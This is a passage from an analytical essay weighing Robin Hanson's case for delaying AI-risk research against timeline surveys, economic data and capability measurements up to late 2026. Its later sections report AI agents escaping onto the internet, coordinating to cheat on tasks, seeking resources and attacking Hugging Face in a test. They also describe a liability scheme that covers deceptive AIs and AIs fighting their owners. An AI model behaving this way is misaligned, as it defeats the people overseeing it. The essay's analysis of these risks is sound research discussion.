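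In Cotton-Barratt's second model, early work attracts later work. It assumes that making a field 1% bigger today keeps it 1% bigger permanently. The crowding ratio then depends only on past work, not on the field's eventual size, and the late case had received about three times as much past work as the early case. The value of work on the early case falls to 0.66 times that of work on the late case. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and warned that using someone else's guesses could reverse the answer.

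Ord added Cotton-Barratt's argument to his essay as a major reason to do some direct research early. But his main recommendation for the following decade was the field-building that Hanson rejects. He guessed that an hour spent recruiting early could produce a hundred hours of later work, which could then go to whatever had turned out to matter. Hanson and Ord agreed that direct research was mostly premature, so their dispute was largely about when human-level AI would arrive. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040, whereas Hanson expected it to take at least a century.

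Ord also noted that nobody can fully separate building a field from doing its research. A movement that stayed abstract for long would have trouble keeping its members, and academics are more likely to join a subject that already has credible results. He warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

### How neglected the problem is

Supporters of early work often reply that so few people work on AI risk that each extra person matters a great deal. That was plainly true in 2015, when there were perhaps 30 researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 400 people in 2022, 100 of them in non-technical work such as policy, and about 1,100 in 2025, split almost evenly between technical and non-technical work. The author based these estimates on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. One reader suspected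 that they were too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2, because earlier counts had needed upward revision. Doubling the 2025 estimate to 2,200 would still leave the field small compared with physics or medicine.

Neglectedness is a weaker argument now than it was then. If the value of one more researcher falls in proportion to the size of the field, a technical researcher who joined in 2025 added about a twentieth as much as one who joined in 2015. A decision made now also depends on how much spending will grow. If 5% of the $37 billion a year goes to AI risk, that would add about $1.85 billion, roughly the total that Manifund expects the funders on its list to give in 2026. Spending would then about double, and by the same assumption each dollar would add about half as much as a dollar does now. Both estimates leave out any gain from better knowledge.

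Hanson complains more about the much larger audience that thinks about the future than about researchers. He told AI Impacts that he would consider it a big win if 100 researchers kept working on AI risk while everyone else in that audience discussed something else. He said that most of those people could do little about AI and that they shamed others into treating it as the priority. He thought other scenarios, such as the one in *The Age of Em*, deserved more of their attention.

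There may have been both too few researchers and too many enthusiasts in 2015, so both sides could be right. But research fields draw recruits and donors from their enthusiasts, so having far fewer enthusiasts might also have meant fewer researchers. Hanson guessed at the number of enthusiasts and gave no count of how they divided their time. If he was right about them, the remedy is for more people to study other futures, and a trained alignment researcher wouldn't help with that by waiting ten years.

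## When waiting should end

Hanson's advice to wait depended on his estimate that AGI was at least a century away.

### Where the century came from

In August 2012 Hanson attended a conference on probability in AI, 21 years after presenting a paper on the subject. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that pace, the remaining distance would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that AGI was at least a century away at current rates, "and maybe a great many centuries".

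He kept asking researchers until 2017. Melanie Mitchell put progress in analogical reasoning at 5%, and Claire Cardie put progress in natural language processing at 20%. Aaron Dollar said robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way, though he saw progress speeding up. Two specialists in constraint satisfaction, which includes problems such as timetabling, said programs had reached human level in their field twenty years before. Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can pick out areas that happened to do well.

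AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (the initials stand for human-level AI) applied his arithmetic to a larger survey of machine learning researchers from 2016. The 107 usable answers implied a median wait of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of what Hanson's sample implied. The answers varied greatly with experience:

| Who answered | Answers | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
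| Hanson's experts, at least 20 years in their field | about 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |

Veterans may give longer estimates because they average recent progress with many slow years. Newcomers may also overrate what they have just seen. Later progress favors the first explanation. Late in 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and similar methods soon spread through many of the subfields Hanson had asked about. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield was speeding up.

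The straight-line projection is also sensitive to the assumption that progress is linear. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that researchers may expect steady exponential growth without thinking of it as acceleration. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance and its total progress doubles every five years. It would reach human level in about 22 years, while Hanson's method gives 380.

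Hanson knew that researchers often gave shorter times, such as 40 or 50 years, when asked directly for a date. He distrusted those answers because people tend to be overconfident about distant, abstract questions. He also noted that researchers gave times about twice as long when asked when most people would lose their jobs. But in the 2016 survey, the median date was 2056 for both the direct question and the fraction-of-progress question. The gap between Hanson and other forecasters therefore came more from whom he asked than from how he asked.

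### Jobs and earlier booms

Hanson also had evidence from the labor market. The O*NET database includes ratings, from one to five, of how automated about 800 kinds of US job are. Hanson told AI Impacts that 25 mostly mundane variables predicted half the variation in these ratings, and that this had hardly changed in 20 years. When a job became more automated, its wages and number of workers barely moved. He thought that if this trend continued, AGI was a long way off.

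He acknowledged that most of this automation had nothing to do with AI research. That makes the trend a poor guide to AI. If AI accounted for 2% of the automation, doubling its contribution would raise the total by only 2%.

His third piece of evidence was that people had been this excited before. Impressive demonstrations set off waves of concern about automation in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. In the 1960s, people thought that a machine able to play chess could surely do anything. Hanson asked what made the boom of the 2010s different. That's a fair question, but the earlier booms do little to answer it. There were only a few, and people would not still be forecasting AGI if one of them had produced it, so even the boom that finally led to AGI would come after the same run of failures.

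In a 2019 exchange, Wei Dai quoted Paul Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that human labor would be obsolete within 10 years, and 35% within 20. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. Christiano had said he was very uncertain about the numbers. If human labor is not obsolete when the 10-year period ends in about 2028, Hanson will have been right about the outcome, but Christiano also thought that outcome was 85% likely.

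### The signs he would accept

When AI Impacts asked what could change his mind, Hanson described several kinds of evidence. Experts could list what makes particular problems hard and track which of those difficulties AI could handle. As fewer remained, they could tell everyone else that it was time to build a field of AI risk research. Hanson thought it might already be time to start this tracking, though not to build the field. Other evidence would be O*NET ratings departing from their trend, or new variables starting to predict which jobs became automated. A new architecture could also prove to be an unusually large single advance, as the transformer arguably did.

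Hanson set a high standard for judging that a machine can handle a problem. Computers had long ago passed the cockroach in processing power, he said, but no machine could do everything a cockroach does. He would be impressed by an artificial insect that could survive in a simulated house full of predators and parasites. He believes intelligence consists mostly of many small abilities that such an environment would test but a neat laboratory task would not.

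Hanson also worried about false alarms. He said enthusiasts had been announcing for fifty years that it was time to colonize space, and people had learned to ignore them. He feared that people would learn to ignore AI warnings too, and then react too late when the danger was real. If a pipe holds, engineers lose credibility for having said it would burst soon, but not for having said it could burst. Hanson thought 100 experts could stay that careful if they weren't surrounded by 100,000 fans.

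Yudkowsky had argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that waiting for an agreed signal was a mistake. He described an experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where a student was filling in a form. 75% of students reported the smoke when they were alone, but only 10% did when two actors sat with them and ignored it. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it at once and nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected nothing comparable before AGI. He noted that even inventors misjudge their own fields. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother achieved it in 1903.

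Hanson's tracking system could work as a fire alarm if most people trusted the trackers. Yudkowsky argues that they wouldn't, because experts would keep disagreeing about what the evidence meant. False alarms would add to the distrust, so both men could be right about how the public behaves. But Hanson's concern about false alarms is a reason to word warnings carefully, not to delay research, which a small group can do without announcing a date.

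### Hanson's position since 2023

In a March 2023 post on *Overcoming Bias*, about three months after ChatGPT came out, Hanson restated his view. He expected AI to transform the economy sometime in the next few centuries, and he expected the change to take about a decade. He thought that was plenty of time for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems. He considered the new chatbots especially unlike the self-improving agents people feared, which would have very broad abilities and hidden intentions. He wanted to continue on the current path and work harder on control once people could see serious, concrete problems.

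Three months later he proposed a compromise for people who disagree about foom. *Foom Liability* (2023) assumes that for every AI that escapes control and kills everyone, there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If near misses were expensive enough, developers would work to prevent them, which would also make the catastrophe less likely. Hanson would hold developers strictly liable, as the law does with owners of dynamite or pet tigers, so they would pay even if they had been careful. They would also need insurance to show they could pay.

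The damages would be D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, while M (above zero) and F (above one) are numbers for lawmakers to choose. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
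- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from others

Suppose M is $1 million, H is $4 million and F is 2. An accident involving none of the conditions would cost the developer $5 million, and one involving four would cost $80 million. Yudkowsky said that if countries enforced the rule worldwide, "I could see it actually helping".

This policy doesn't require anyone to agree on when AGI will arrive. A developer that expects trouble soon has a reason to spend money on control soon, and its insurer has a reason to insist on it. But the policy can't be enforced after a catastrophe that leaves no courts, so it depends on near misses coming first. Lawmakers would also have to pass it before the harm happened, which makes it an example of useful early work.

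Hanson continued to argue against near-term doom in conversations with the writer Richard Hanania in 2023 and the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2024. Hanania wrote in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that their conversation had made him much more optimistic that his children would reach adulthood.

Hanson's latest full post on AI risk appears to be *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, from September 2025. It reviews a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training an AI gives people little idea of what it will want once it is far more powerful. They also argue that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill everyone. Hanson replied that the same reasoning would count against any descendants who change, including human ones whose culture drifts. He also doubted that people can influence AIs only at the start, and wrote that there might be a long period in which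 people could watch how AIs behave and reward the behavior they like.

One reader answered with an analogy to car engines. Engineers who understand an engine can change it without breaking it, but random changes to its blueprint will ruin it. On this view, the danger comes from undirected change, and a long period of reacting to AIs would help only if people could tell which changes were bad. The review predates the events of 2026, so we can't infer from it what Hanson thinks of them.

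### The signs in late 2026

The evidence on AI capability has changed sharply. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising tenfold each year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued for another year, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

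This is close to the tracking system Hanson asked for, though it doesn't meet his insect standard. Tasks with checkable answers leave out much of the messiness he thinks makes real work hard. But METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

In 2019 Hanson said he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad AI experience who thought AGI was almost here. Such people are now easy to find. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano responded to METR's report by predicting that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and calling for a pause. Hanson has said that outsiders should discount requests for more money from people who are paid to work on a problem. But people outside alignment have changed their minds too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said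 in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly, and that two months later, after trying new ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, the opposite of the false alarms Hanson feared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test, and none of the questions was about whether AI would escape control. If Christiano's prediction has not come true by the end of 2027, people could take later warnings less seriously, as Hanson feared.

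The economy looks much calmer:

- **Business use.** A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup found in November that 16% of US employees use it at work every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.
- **Employment.** US unemployment was 4.0% in November, HRD America reported. Fortune's article gives Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, in a labor force of about 170 million. Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.
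- **Share of the economy.** Todd put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, which equals about 0.3% of US output. Investment is much larger. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune in October, or more than 2% of US output, although some of that is for other purposes or other countries.

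Someone looking only at these numbers could reasonably think AI was following the path of earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take that view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) explains how both sets of evidence could be accurate. Most production needs many different tasks, and the slowest one limits the whole. If AI does 80% of the work on a product and people do the other 20% at their old speed, output per worker can rise at most fivefold, even if the AI works instantly. If AI eventually takes over nearly all the slow tasks, Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% a year, compared with about 2% per person in the US over the past 150 years. Jones joined Anthropic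 in June 2026, after finishing the article.

Employers may also be slow to use what AI can already do. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026) estimated that ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of about 35. Many of his former colleagues objected, which fits Yudkowsky's prediction that experts would still be arguing when the evidence was strong. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* finds that economists mostly agree that disruption will be modest in the short term. They disagree about whether AI will then level off as an aid to workers or go on to do nearly all valuable work.

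If Jones is right, economic data are a late warning sign. Output and employment could look normal until AI takes over the last slow tasks, and then change quickly. Some dangers, such as AIs running most firms, would not arise before then, but others could. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, and their abilities didn't depend on the share of businesses using AI.

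### Whether waiting was right, and whether it still is

Recent fast progress doesn't prove that Hanson's advice was bad when he gave it. In 2008, researchers had little to study. The veteran AI researchers he questioned four years later mostly reported slow, steady progress, so anyone who trusted them had good reason to wait.

By 2019 the case for waiting was weaker, because the larger survey and Christiano's numbers were available. His 15% chance over ten years is about 1.6% a year, roughly three times the half-percent that Hanson agreed would justify doing something if AGI could arrive without visible stages. Even someone who gave Christiano a one-in-three chance of being right would have reached that level. To still favor waiting, a person needed to be confident either that AGI was a century away, as Hanson estimated, or that a clear warning would come with enough time left to act on it.

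Judging by the evidence of late 2026, Hanson's criteria no longer justify waiting to work on control. In March 2023, his condition for starting was that people could see concrete, serious problems. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) recounts several from the summer of that year, including AI agents that got out onto the internet, coordinated to cheat on their tasks and tried to acquire resources. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Researchers can now study the systems involved, change how developers train them, and see whether the failures stop.

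Someone who shares Hanson's outlook could reply that companies can fix such faults as they appear, and that the calm job market shows AGI is still distant. But in 2019 Hanson said that job data would mainly show when to prepare people for changes in the labor market, and that they weren't relevant to whether to start safety work early. He based that decision on experts' judgments of how many hard problems remained, and many of those experts now think there are few.
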